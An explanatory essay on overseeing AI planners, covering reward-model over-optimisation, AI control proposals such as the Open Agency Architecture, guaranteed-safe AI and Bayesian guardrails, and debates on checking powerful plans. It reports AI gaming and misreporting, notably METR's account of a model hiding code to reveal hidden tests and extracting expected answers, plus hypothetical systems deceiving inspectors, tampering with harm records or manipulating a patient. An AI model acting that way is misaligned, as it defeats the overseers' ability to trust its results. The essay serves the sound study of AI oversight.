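At first the optimiser helps users, because revenue and engagement had been badly neglected. A reviewer who checked partway through would see both the objective and users' welfare rising, and would probably approve. The later losses are small here only because the floor is zero.

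Not every omission is dangerous. The theorem assumes that everything people value competes for the same limited resources. If a reservoir planner's objective omits the wetland below the dam, the planner scores higher for each litre it keeps back, so it has an incentive to dry the wetland out. Omitting the colour of the pumping station probably has no effect. The theorem also assumes that the optimiser pursues one fixed objective to the limit, and a planner choosing among three modest plans for next year is far from doing that.

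Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much designers would have to tell a very capable agent about their preferences to make it safe. They consider fixed objectives that score only outcomes, whether written by hand or learned from human choices. Under their conditions, virtually any such objective leads a sufficiently capable agent to a catastrophe unless the designers supply an impractically large amount of information. The danger comes from the agent's competence. A robot with an untrained network falls over and lies there, while a superintelligent robot pursuing an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world. The argument is strongest for an agent that knows its environment and maximises its objective exactly, as their model assumes. They also conclude that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount would yield good results.

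A town that gets a plan worth 23 when it could have had one worth 32 is still better off than if it had not used the planner, so falling short of the best plan need not be a catastrophe. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund et al., 2026) therefore measures results against two other reference points. The first is the value people would have if nobody deployed the agent. The second, usually far lower, is the value of a simple course of events unrelated to what people want. A robot that knocks over a vase leaves the world just below the first. The closer an agent brings the world to the second, the more it has undone of what people have built up, and the greater the catastrophe.

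### Experiments with reward models

The best measurements of these effects come from training language models. Developers often ask people which of two answers they prefer, then train a second network, called a reward model, to predict those preferences. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the reward model serves as its objective.

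Gao and colleagues studied how real quality changes as a language model gets better at earning this score. Asking people at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimised against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers and they keep the one the proxy scores highest. In reinforcement learning, they train the language model itself to write answers that the proxy scores more highly.

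To measure how far the optimised model had moved from the original, they used the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Writing $d$ for this distance, they found that the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that differ between the two methods and depend on the size of the proxy and its training data. Both curves rise, reach a peak and then fall, while the proxy's own score keeps rising. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and is back where it started at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$.

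Larger proxies and more data both improved gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters did not over-optimise more than one with 1.2 billion. This is mildly reassuring, but Gao and colleagues tested only those two sizes.

Independent normal noise can't explain the decline, because under the formula for $E[V\mid V+X=u]$ the gold score would never fall. Gao and colleagues mainly blame what David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant call extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation moves the answers outside the range the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe an adversarial form, in which the system manipulates the measure. Gao and colleagues thought their models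 were too weak to do that, and warned that their curves might not hold for stronger ones.

Developers often try to prevent over-optimisation by penalising KL divergence, which keeps the model close to the original. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, this worked much like stopping the training early. Kwa and colleagues proved that the penalty can fail completely. If the reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the original model, by very rarely giving absurdly high-scoring answers. But when they tested two openly available reward models, the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They therefore suspect that the decline Gao and colleagues saw arose instead because the answers with the largest scoring errors also tend to be bad.

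Later work has confirmed parts of this and complicated others. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found how the peak depends on the amount of data, which Gao and colleagues had not been able to describe cleanly. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the achievable gain grows roughly as

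$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons ($M$). The square root of $\log M$ fitted the peaks very well, though plain $\log M$ did almost as well. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40%. The formula also implies that developers should let the KL budget grow only as fast as the logarithm of the data. As in the earlier study, another model stood in for people, so neither result covers the gap between the labels people give and what they actually want.

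This rise and fall does not always happen. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that adds the same constant to every score gets every score wrong but still ranks all answers correctly. The outcome depends on whether the proxy's errors favour the behaviour that optimisation rewards.

In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal-reasoning experiment, training raised the proxy reward but cut accuracy on 320 held-out questions by 43 percentage points. The trained model got 141 questions wrong that it had previously got right, and corrected only 4. Meanwhile, its answers grew longer, cited more sources and used more legal jargon, so an official who judged them by how lawyerly they looked would have seen steady improvement.

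*CriticHack* (2026) describes a case that is harder to notice. Robots trained on a visual reward succeeded at their tasks more often, but one kind of mistake also became more common. The usual test for over-optimisation would miss this because it checks for a fall in overall performance.

### Objectives that nobody can read

In all these experiments, the researchers knew which reward they were optimising. It is harder to know which goal a trained system ends up with. Nobody can look up $U$ in today's AI agents, so overseers have to infer it from the training data, the rewards and the written instructions. But these only shaped an agent's behaviour on the cases it met in training, and several different goals may fit those cases equally well.

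Suppose developers train a reservoir system with a reward for keeping the dam intact, and during training the dam stays intact whenever the water gauge reads below a red line. The system could learn to protect the dam or to keep the reading below the line, and it would behave the same way in both cases unless the gauge stuck or the system found a way to alter the reading. The developers could not find out which goal it had learned by checking the stated reward. Gao and colleagues mention a similar real case, in which a robotic hand learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

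Recent agents also do things that their written instructions forbid. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task disallows. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

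METR then calculated the model's 50% time horizon under three scoring rules:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | not given |

Results from the same runs differ by a factor of more than 20, depending on one clause in the scoring rule. METR doesn't regard any of the three results as a robust measure of the model's ability. This also gives overseers a reason to be wary of track records, because a rule that failed to detect the cheating would have made the model look far more capable.

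It is less clear what goal the model learned. The cheating is consistent with a model that learned to pass tests by whatever means worked, but METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks also affect how often models cheat. Still, the cheating shows that a written rule against a strategy is weak evidence that the system won't use it.

### Uncertain, tested and revised objectives

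Someone who favours deferring to planners can answer that designers could start by giving the planner several candidate objectives, with a probability for each, rather than one perfect objective. Suppose the designers of the reservoir objective, which scored a burst dam at −100, think there is a 20% chance that the right figure is −1,000. The average score for a burst dam is then −280, plan B drops from 56 points to 38, and plan C has the highest score, at 54. Even a 2.3% chance of the worse figure would change the recommendation.

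This protects the town against doubts that somebody had. If none of the candidate objectives mentions the wetland, averaging them won't save it.

Small-scale tests can uncover some of what the designers overlooked if they include a search. If a loophole occurs in one of every thousand plans, checking 1,000 random plans would still miss it 37% of the time. It is better to let the planner optimise hard on small problems and then study the highest-scoring plans. In *Better Call Reward*, accuracy on a separate set of 84 questions fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step training run, so a check in the first tenth of the run would have detected the problem. But that check relied on known answers, which a town does not have for a 50-year water policy. A small test also cannot reveal loopholes that only a much larger search would reach.

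Designers can also revise the objective as they go. At each review, people put the attributes that currently matter most to them into the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this works in their model if the optimiser wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react before the objective goes out of date. In the website example, a review at the "partway" stage could switch the objective before diversity collapsed. If the optimiser may be wasteful, the only guaranteed protection is to turn it off at once. They also show that an optimiser would be safe if it left every attribute outside the objective unchanged, but it is hard to see how to build one when nobody has a complete list of those attributes.

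Revising a reward model means collecting fresh human judgements and training a new model. If the curves Gao and colleagues found hold in every round, splitting the optimisation into $k$ rounds adds $\beta d\log k$ to the final gold score. Going from one round to two therefore adds as much as going from eight to sixteen. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise reports that retraining slows over-optimisation, with smaller gains each time.

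So these measures help most with mistakes that show up early and that the town can undo, such as a bad pumping schedule. A burst dam meets neither condition. Revision can also spoil the evidence that overseers rely on. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly overt and that OpenAI had itself caught and reported incidents. If a later model showed much less misbehaviour, METR could become more worried, because the model might have learned to avoid detection.

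## Checking the model of the world

A planner with the right objective can still choose badly if its model of the world is wrong. In the reservoir example, plan B had the highest expected score, 56, when the planner gave the hidden fault a probability of 0.1. If we raise that probability to 0.15 and lower the ordinary year's by the same amount, the expected scores become 50 for A, 47 for B and 50.5 for C. The planner now recommends plan C, filling the reservoir partway, even though the objective and the predicted outcomes haven't changed.

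If the fault's probability rises further and the ordinary year's falls by the same amount, plan B is best up to a fault probability of about 11.8%, plan C from there to 15.7%, and plan A after that. Few towns could estimate the fault's probability that precisely. Even with records from 900 similar dams, the standard error would be one percentage point, which is barely enough to tell 10% from 12%. But a small error near a switching point does little harm. If the true figure is 15% and the planner uses 10%, the town loses only 3.5 points by following plan B. If the true figure is 30%, it loses 30 points. Reviewers should therefore worry less about small errors in the probabilities than about dangers that the model omits or grossly underestimates.

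### What the overseers would review

Overseers have to check the model's causal predictions as well as its probabilities, and past records can be misleading about causes. Suppose engineers usually lower a reservoir when they suspect a fault in the dam. Low reservoirs would then have a worse record of dam failures than full ones, and a model that learned only this correlation would favour keeping the water high. Overseers can't detect this mistake from the failure figures alone, but they can correct it if they know why the engineers lowered the water.

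Overseers need to check the data separately. If nobody has filled this reservoir to the top in thirty years, every prediction about a full reservoir is an extrapolation. A planner makes such gaps more dangerous because it searches for plans that look good in the model, including plans that look good only because the model is wrong. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors call these plans "false treasures". *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) attributes them to the usual way of fitting models to data, which can leave a model overconfident about situations that are rare in its data.

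The hardest thing to check is the translation between the model's concepts and human ones. A model that engineers write by hand will contain a variable labelled "crack in the dam", but a trained neural network contains millions of unlabelled numbers. Some pattern among them may track the crack, but somebody has to find it. AI safety researchers call this problem ontology identification, because a model's ontology is the set of things it represents the world as made of.

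Asking the network does not reliably solve the problem. If developers train it to answer questions about dams by rewarding answers that match the engineers' own, it might learn to report the state of the dam, or it might learn to predict what the engineers would conclude from their instruments. Both strategies earn the full reward whenever the engineers are right. They differ only when the instruments mislead the engineers, which is when the town most needs the right answer. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed this problem in 2021 under the name "eliciting latent knowledge", where "latent" means not directly observed. Bengio and colleagues point out that well-calibrated probabilities don't solve it, because a system can accurately predict how often people will write a sentence without indicating whether the sentence is true.

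### The Open Agency Architecture

One way to avoid the translation problem is to have the model written in human concepts from the start. David Dalrymple, a researcher who publishes as davidad, drafted the design that most explicitly gives people the job of checking it. davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, separates learning about the world from planning, and planning from acting. He wanted a system powerful enough to end what he calls the acute risk period, the years in which somebody might build a catastrophically dangerous AI, without itself causing a catastrophe. It would work roughly as follows:

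1. Representatives of the people affected agree, with help from an agenda-setting system, on which principles and outcomes are open to negotiation.
2. AI "modellers" write formal models of how the world works, and people review the changes much as programmers review each other's code. Some modellers search for courses of events that the current model allows but that would greatly surprise a human.
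3. Other AI services help people state what they want in the model's terms. Some of these look for outcomes that satisfy the statement but that people would probably hate.
4. A learning algorithm searches for policies, which are rules for what to do in each situation. A simulator whose correctness people have formally verified looks for ways in which each policy could go wrong.
5. A bargaining program picks a compromise between the stakeholders. They read reports on the proposed policy, and on what would happen without it, and vote on whether to deploy it.
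6. The deployed policy makes only high-level decisions, and delegates detailed work to narrower systems that run for a short time.

In the reservoir town, the second step might turn up a year in which the dam bursts at half its capacity. The engineers would then have found either an error in the model, if they know this is impossible, or a danger they had overlooked, if they can't rule it out. Checking such cases seems a better use of their time than reading the whole model.

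Under this design, reviewers can divide the work of checking the model. A hydrologist might approve the rainfall model and a structural engineer the dam model, while the town's officials defer to both experts. A record of every edit shows who has reviewed it, where reviewers defer to each other, and where they have agreed to disagree, so the officials can find out whose judgment they are relying on.

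Reviewers also don't have to agree on a single probability for the fault, because the model uses credal sets, which are sets of probability distributions. For example, the model could give the chance of a fault as a range from 5% to 15%, and a policy would then have to be acceptable at every value in that range.

All this depends on people being able to fully understand a model accurate enough for the task, which davidad calls the Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis. He calls the hypothesis speculative, but thinks it is much more plausible than extracting latent knowledge from a network trained to do everything at once. He also assumes that people can find understandable conditions that keep humanity safe, that computers will be able to verify policies soon enough, and that a time limit can stop the system from locking in its decisions.

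If any of these assumptions fails, davidad expects people to notice before deployment, so the result would be "a flop rather than a catastrophe". That is convincing for verification, because nobody deploys the policy without a proof. It is less convincing for the model of the world, because a model that omits something no scientist knows about could pass every review.

In March 2024, davidad marked the draft as largely outdated. His newer plan is Safeguarded AI, a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). He still considers the plan an open agency architecture.

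### What a safety proof covers

Dalrymple and sixteen co-authors described a wider family of such designs in 2024. A "guaranteed safe" AI system, as Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define it, comes with a quantitative safety guarantee based on three components. The world model predicts how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification lays down which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks the system against the specification, using the model. In symbols,

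$$m:S\times A\to\mathcal{P}\big(\Delta(O\times S)\big),\qquad \psi:\Pi\times M\to[0,1]$$

The world model $m$ takes a state of the world in $S$ and an action in $A$, and gives a set of probability distributions over the next state and the next observation, which belongs to $O$. $\Pi$ is the set of all policies and $M$ is the set of all world models. The specification $\psi$ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy $\pi$ and a model $m$. The verifier calculates or estimates $\psi(\pi,m)$, and the system passes if the result falls in a permitted range.

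Suppose the town's specification is that the chance of a burst must not exceed 1%, and the model puts the chance of a fault between 5% and 15%. Under plan B, the dam bursts if there is a fault, so the chance of a burst could be as high as 15%, and the verifier rejects the plan. Under plans A and C, the dam doesn't burst in any of the three worlds, so both pass. Using the original probabilities, the planner then recommends C, which scores 54 against A's 50.

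A very capable but untrustworthy AI could search for the proof, because checking a finished proof is far easier than finding one. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code can do the checking, so the overseers need to understand only that code. The proof can also cover every input that the model allows, which testing cannot do. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day.

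But the proof holds only relative to the model and the specification. If the modellers leave out the faulty dam, plan B will pass with a valid proof. The specification in the example also does not protect the wetland below the dam. The computer that runs the policy can fail too, and attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple rule for combining a proof with doubts about the model. Suppose the proof covers $n$ steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step. The policy should then satisfy the specification in the real world with probability at least

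$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

If the reservoir model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong each day, the chance that it stays right for a whole year is only about 69%. To raise that to 99%, the daily chance of being wrong would have to be below about one in 36,000. The real risk of a burst dam may be smaller, because a failure of the model doesn't always lead to one. But the verifier can't calculate the daily chance, $\varepsilon$, so somebody has to estimate it from outside the model.

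The model can also be wrong about basic facts, such as where the system is running. Suppose a company tests an AI system's hacking skills on a network the company believes is isolated, but a misconfiguration lets the system reach the computers of real organisations. A safety proof that assumed the intended configuration would be valid, but it would not apply to the actual test.

One precaution is to keep comparing the model's predictions with what happens, and to switch the system off when they diverge. Switching off a self-driving car in traffic is dangerous, so Dalrymple and colleagues call for a simpler backup that can bring the system to a safe state. They also suggest verifying a system for a limited period and renewing its permission only after a fresh check. Both precautions are better suited to gradual problems, such as a drifting gauge, than to sudden ones, such as a dam bursting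 without warning.

### Objections about people, biology and size

How much people can check depends on what kind of model they have. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model | What people would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data | Behaviour in tests |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can read | Its predictions |
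| 2 | A trained system that generates causal models | Whether it takes established scientific models seriously |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Every mechanism |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical law | The physics, the starting conditions and the proof checker |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | The specification and the proof checker |

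One system can mix levels. A town could use a strict model for its sluice gates and a looser one for its water customers.

Human behaviour is difficult for any such model to capture. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a readable and highly accurate model of a person would amount to an artificial general intelligence. They propose that the model should include a range of things each person might do, without assigning probabilities, and that the verifier should check the policy against all of them. This makes the guarantee more believable but rules out many useful plans. If the neighbouring town might refuse to sell its water, no verifier can guarantee that plan A will supply enough. Most large plans rely on somebody's cooperation, so overseers would often have to choose between a weak guarantee and a questionable assumption about people.

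Biology raises a different problem. Even a perfect theory of physics wouldn't be enough to determine whether a new molecule is poisonous, because that also depends on facts about human cells. Dalrymple and colleagues say that modellers must infer these facts from data and treat them with suitable caution. The guarantee for a new drug would then be only as good as the biological data behind it.

Some critics think the world is too complicated to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, so the guarantee weakens as the model gets less reliable. They add that an AI system able to carry out a complicated and dangerous plan would itself need an accurate model, so accurate models must be possible if such systems are. Their argument shows that an accurate model could exist, but not that people could read it. Carrying out a dangerous plan also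 requires predicting the results of only that plan, while a safety proof has to cover everything the system might do.

Their last reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least puts them in writing, where regulators and the public can challenge them. This is the strongest of their three replies, because it holds even if the guarantee turns out to be weak. They compare AI to bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but with better theory the rate fell below 0.4% per decade.

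Davidad agrees that a useful neural network will always contain more than anyone understands. He proposes that people review everything the AI learns before using it to act, and discard whatever they can't follow. He thinks this could work for models of the world but not for policies. In Go, for example, the rules fit on a page, but the best way to play is beyond any human. He cites Google's several billion lines of code, each reviewed by at least three people, as evidence that people can review something enormous. But programmers can also run code to see whether it works, while the most important part of a world model may describe a disaster that has never happened.

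AI systems would write most of the world model, so reviewers would be checking the work of systems that they may not trust. They could ask other AI systems to explain it, but davidad warns that reading a language model's explanation is no substitute for understanding the world model, because these explanations are often untrue. He said he would prefer AI that people could trust without vetting every change, but feared it would not arrive in time. He describes his plan as a compromise, and accepts that it doesn't produce a system that people would be "happy for humanity to defer to forever".

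A commenter thought this was the wrong standard, arguing that the central problem is to build a system that gains whatever understanding an impressive task requires and people lack, without killing them. The danger would then begin while the AI was learning the model, before any planning. davidad replied that the learning step would mostly consolidate existing science, and that superhuman ingenuity would be needed later, in engineering. If he is right, experts could check most of the model against what they already know, but if the task needs new science, their review will be weakest in the most important parts.

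### Scientist AI

Bengio, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, has proposed a different use for a world model. The "Scientist AI" he and his colleagues describe would explain the world and answer questions about it, but would not pursue goals in it. One of its two components generates theories that could explain the available data. The other, called the inference machine, estimates the probability that a given answer to a question is true.

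The system would keep many theories at once and weight each by its probability given the data $D$:

$$P(\tau\mid D)\;\propto\;P(\tau)\,P(D\mid\tau)$$

Here $\tau$ is a theory, $P(D\mid\tau)$ is the probability of the data if the theory is true, and $P(\tau)$ is the theory's prior probability. The prior halves with every extra bit needed to write the theory down, so a theory ten bits longer than another has a prior 1,024 times smaller. To answer a question, the system averages the theories' answers using these weights.

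The averaging is meant to prevent overconfidence. Suppose two theories explain a dam's history equally well, and only one of them predicts a burst if the town fills the reservoir. Ordinary training can settle on either theory, because both fit the data. The Scientist AI would keep both and report a substantial chance of a burst.

The AI would also treat "the dam is sound" and "an inspector wrote that the dam is sound" as separate claims. The first is one possible cause of the second, along with the inspector's mistakes and motives. This is how Bengio and colleagues hope to elicit latent knowledge. They expect the preference for short theories to keep the two claims separate. But the system would still have to find the right causes, and the inspector's report may be its only evidence.

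Bengio and colleagues argue that the system would get safer with more computing power, because the inference machine should come closer to the correct probabilities, meaning those that follow from the data and the prior. But if the data never recorded the fault, more computing power won't add it. The theory generator may also miss good theories. Bengio and colleagues compare its task to that of a visually impaired person who has to find all the world's mountains with only an altimeter. They would start the system with existing human theories to guard against forgetting what people already know. As of 2025, researchers had tried these methods only on theories small enough for a network much smaller than the leading AI models.

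A system that only answers questions can still affect the world. If it predicts a water shortage, people may hoard water and cause one. Several different predictions might each come true if published, and the system could then choose among them. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the system what would happen if nobody ever saw its answer. That removes the choice, but the prediction may be wrong once people do see it. They also admit that a user could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next and then doing it, much as Tallinn warned in 2011.

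They therefore want to use it as a guardrail that blocks any action whose estimated chance of harm is too high. The guardrail could protect people from a separate planner, or from misuse of the Scientist AI itself. They say the guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it guards, so that the AI can't easily get around it. The overseers would defer to the guardrail's risk estimate, but could still set the acceptable level of risk.

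### A bound on the chance of harm

Averaging over theories can hide a danger that only an unpopular theory predicts. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. If that member is in the minority, a vote could approve a disastrous action. Going by the most worried member would be safe, but it would block nearly every action, because somebody can nearly always invent a theory on which an action is disastrous. They propose listening to the most worried member whose theory is still plausible.

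Suppose the town has three theories about its dam:

| Theory | Probability given the data | Chance of a burst if the town fills the reservoir |
|---|---|---|
| The dam is sound | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| Old repairs have weakened it | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Water is eroding its foundation | 0.05 | 0.60 |

The average chance of a burst is 0.007 + 0.025 + 0.030 = 0.062, or 6.2%, so a town that accepted risks of up to 20% would fill the reservoir.

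To decide which theories are plausible, we rank them from most to least probable. We keep a theory if its probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of that theory and every theory ranked above it. With $\alpha=0.1$, we drop the erosion theory, because its probability of 0.05 is less than a tenth of the total, which is 1. The worst remaining estimate is 0.10, so the town still fills the reservoir. With $\alpha=0.04$, we keep the erosion theory, so the worst estimate is 0.60 and the guardrail blocks the plan.

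Write $\mathcal{I}^{\alpha}$ for the theories that remain, $\tau^{*}$ for the true theory, $H=1$ for harm and $x$ for the proposed action and its circumstances. Bengio and colleagues prove that if $\alpha<\delta\,P(\tau^{*})$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, at every point in time and for every action,

$$P(H=1\mid x,\tau^{*},D)\;\le\;\max_{\tau\in\mathcal{I}^{\alpha}}P(H=1\mid x,\tau,D)$$

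If the true theory is among the plausible ones, the true chance of harm is no higher than the worst estimate among them. The proof works because the true theory is unlikely to lose most of its credibility as evidence comes in, so it will probably remain plausible.

The condition on $\alpha$ uses $P(\tau^{*})$, the prior probability of the true theory, which nobody knows. If that prior is 0.2, then $\alpha=0.04$ gives a little under 80% confidence, and 99% confidence requires an $\alpha$ below 0.002. If each extra bit needed to describe a theory halves its prior, a complicated true theory has a tiny prior, and $\alpha$ must be even smaller. The guardrail must then account for many theories that predict harm until the data count strongly against them, and there is far less data on rare disasters than on everyday events. If the true theory isn't among the candidates, its prior is zero and the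 bound doesn't apply.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler bound for cases in which every observation is an independent draw from the same source. It uses the single theory with the highest product of probability and predicted harm, which in the table is the erosion theory, at 0.030. The bound holds once there is enough data, but the theorem doesn't give the amount. A planner's actions change what it observes next, so real observations are rarely independent draws from the same source.

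One experiment tested the guardrails on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers. An agent tried to earn as much as possible over at most 25 pulls, but the machine exploded and killed it if any single reward was too high. Each setting was run for 10,000 rounds. With a small $\alpha$, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it blocked few actions and the agent often died. At intermediate values, the guardrail did about as well as averaging over the theories, so the experiment gives no clear sign that the proven bound beats the plain average in practice.

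A separate test covered levers with a true 50% chance of an explosion. With a large $\alpha$, the guardrail usually underestimated the danger of these levers, even though it overestimated the danger of most actions. An overseer who checked only how often the guardrail overestimated danger would have missed this. Accurate estimates also don't keep an agent safe if the threshold for acceptable risk is too high. An agent that takes a 10% risk on each of 25 pulls has about a 93% chance of dying, so even a guardrail that knew the true theory allowed many deaths at that threshold.

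Bengio and colleagues list several problems that must be solved before the theorem can be turned into a usable guardrail. A full theory of the world is too large to calculate with, and nobody yet knows how to limit the guardrail's excess caution. A neural network would have to estimate the probabilities, and the agent might learn to find loopholes in those estimates.

The translation problem also arises with the meaning of "harm". $H=1$ means that harm has occurred on one theory, and that somebody has recorded harm on a rival theory. As long as the records are accurate, the two theories make the same predictions, so no amount of data favours either. If a sensor fails and a harm goes unrecorded, the data will favour the rival, because the data consist of records. With a small enough $\alpha$, both theories stay on the list until the first such failure. If the true theory also counts tampering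 with the records as harm, the guardrail could block the first attempt to tamper. But after an unnoticed failure, the guardrail could start to treat unrecorded harm as no harm.

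## Checking the plan itself

Suppose the town has reviewed the objective and the model of the world as well as it can, and the planner has produced a plan. If the plan is "fill the reservoir partway", an official can ask what happens if the dam is faulty, then decide whether to approve it. A more capable planner might produce a thousand-page plan for the region's water over the next fifty years, including steps whose purpose no engineer recognises. An output check on that plan works only if somebody who could not have written it can still tell whether it is good.

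### Asking the planner to explain

Karnofsky's design ended with a display that would break the plan into parts and show its predicted consequences. Yudkowsky, in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, asked what such a display could contain. Suppose the operator of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997, asks why it recommends a pawn move. The true answer is a search tree of billions of possible move sequences, each ending in a position the program has scored, and it is too large for anyone to read. A short answer such as "the pawn protects the king" would be readable, but it isn't how the program chose the move, so an operator who checked it would not be checking the program's actual calculation.

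In his second example, a planner recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer. The prediction depends on how the protein folds, which people could not verify by reading the answer. But a laboratory can make the protein, determine its shape and test it on cancer cells without following the planner's reasoning.

A designer might respond by making clarity part of the objective. The planner would then also choose its explanation by the predicted effect on the reader. Yudkowsky passes on an example of the danger from a commenter, Viliam_Bur. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system tells him that he will inevitably die of it soon, and that this report is 99.999% reliable. The patient despairs and kills himself, which eliminates the disease at no cost and fulfills the prediction that he would die soon.

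Different objectives lead to different failures. An objective that rewards accurate predictions allows self-fulfilling reports. One that rewards only a good outcome allows false reports whenever they would lead the patient to do what the system rates highest. One that rewards the patient's happiness gives the system a reason to persuade him to take drugs. Yudkowsky doesn't claim that any one of these failures is certain. He argues that even if a system is told to "just make suggestions", somebody still has to do the hard part, which is specifying what makes one suggestion better than another.

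A commenter called Eli sketched a planning oracle meant to avoid these traps. It generates hundreds or even millions of plans that would reach the user's goal, and a separate model of the user ranks them. An interface then explains the best plans, if necessary by writing textbooks on whole fields the AI invented, and points out the consequences most likely to upset the user. Eli nearly ranked the plans by how likely the user was to approve them, but realised that this would reward deception and instead used how much the user would like them.

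The ranking and the warnings both rely on the model of the user, so if that model leaves out something the user cares about, the ranking doesn't account for it and the interface doesn't show it. Eli lists this weakness among the unsolved problems, and suggests giving teams of people a lot of time to explore each plan and preferring plans that people can reverse.

### Can a plan be both powerful and checkable?

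Yudkowsky made a stronger claim in *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay on the site of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute). The essay concerns "pivotal acts", which are acts powerful enough to save the world from dangerous AI. He argues that people can't perform such an act today, so a plan for one must use something about the world that they don't know, even if it is only that these steps lead to that result. People therefore can't work out all of the plan's effects from their own knowledge. If they could, he argues, the AI would have to be much weaker than humans in that domain. He concludes that humans can't check any plan powerful enough to save the world. He adds that an AI that understands its situation can choose its visible outputs to deceive the people inspecting them.

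He compares the overseers to thirteenth-century people who receive the design of an air conditioner. Even if the design were correct, they couldn't see why the air would come out cold, because the machine relies on physical laws they don't know.

The comparison also shows a gap in the argument. If those people had a working machine, they could stand in front of it and feel the cold air, but they couldn't learn from that whether it would catch fire in its tenth year. Yudkowsky's argument is a strong reason to doubt that people can foresee every effect of a plan, but a much weaker one to doubt that they can confirm a particular effect. Checking a pivotal act requires foreseeing every effect, since nobody can try it out beforehand.

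Christiano replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees that powerful AI systems may well disempower humanity deliberately, but he thinks Yudkowsky is probably wrong about checking and clearly overconfident. He writes that in research and development, verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He also rejects the idea that success depends on one pivotal act, because AI systems could reduce the danger in many ways, such as through safety research and convincing demonstrations of the risk. He expects early systems to carry out large projects by combining skills they learned on small tasks with quick feedback. On this view, overseers would seldom have to approve an enormous plan before seeing any of it work. They could approve a water policy one pipeline at a time and see how each performed.

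Even skilled reviewers can end up approving mostly bad plans if good ones are rare enough. *What’s Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* raises this worry in a semi-fictional dialogue with John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher. In it, an optimistic researcher asks an oracle for 100 plans to cure cancer and expects about half of them to be reasonable. The Wentworth character thinks this estimate is far too high. He argues that most plans don't work, and that most of those that do involve acquiring resources and power. Most ways of acquiring power, he says, harm people, because a plan that respects human values has to meet many more conditions than one that doesn't.

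Some invented numbers show how much depends on this. Let $s$ be the share of the planner's proposals that are safe. Suppose reviewers approve every safe plan and catch 99% of the unsafe ones. The chance that an approved plan is safe is then

$$P(\text{safe}\mid\text{approved})=\frac{s}{s+0.01(1-s)}$$

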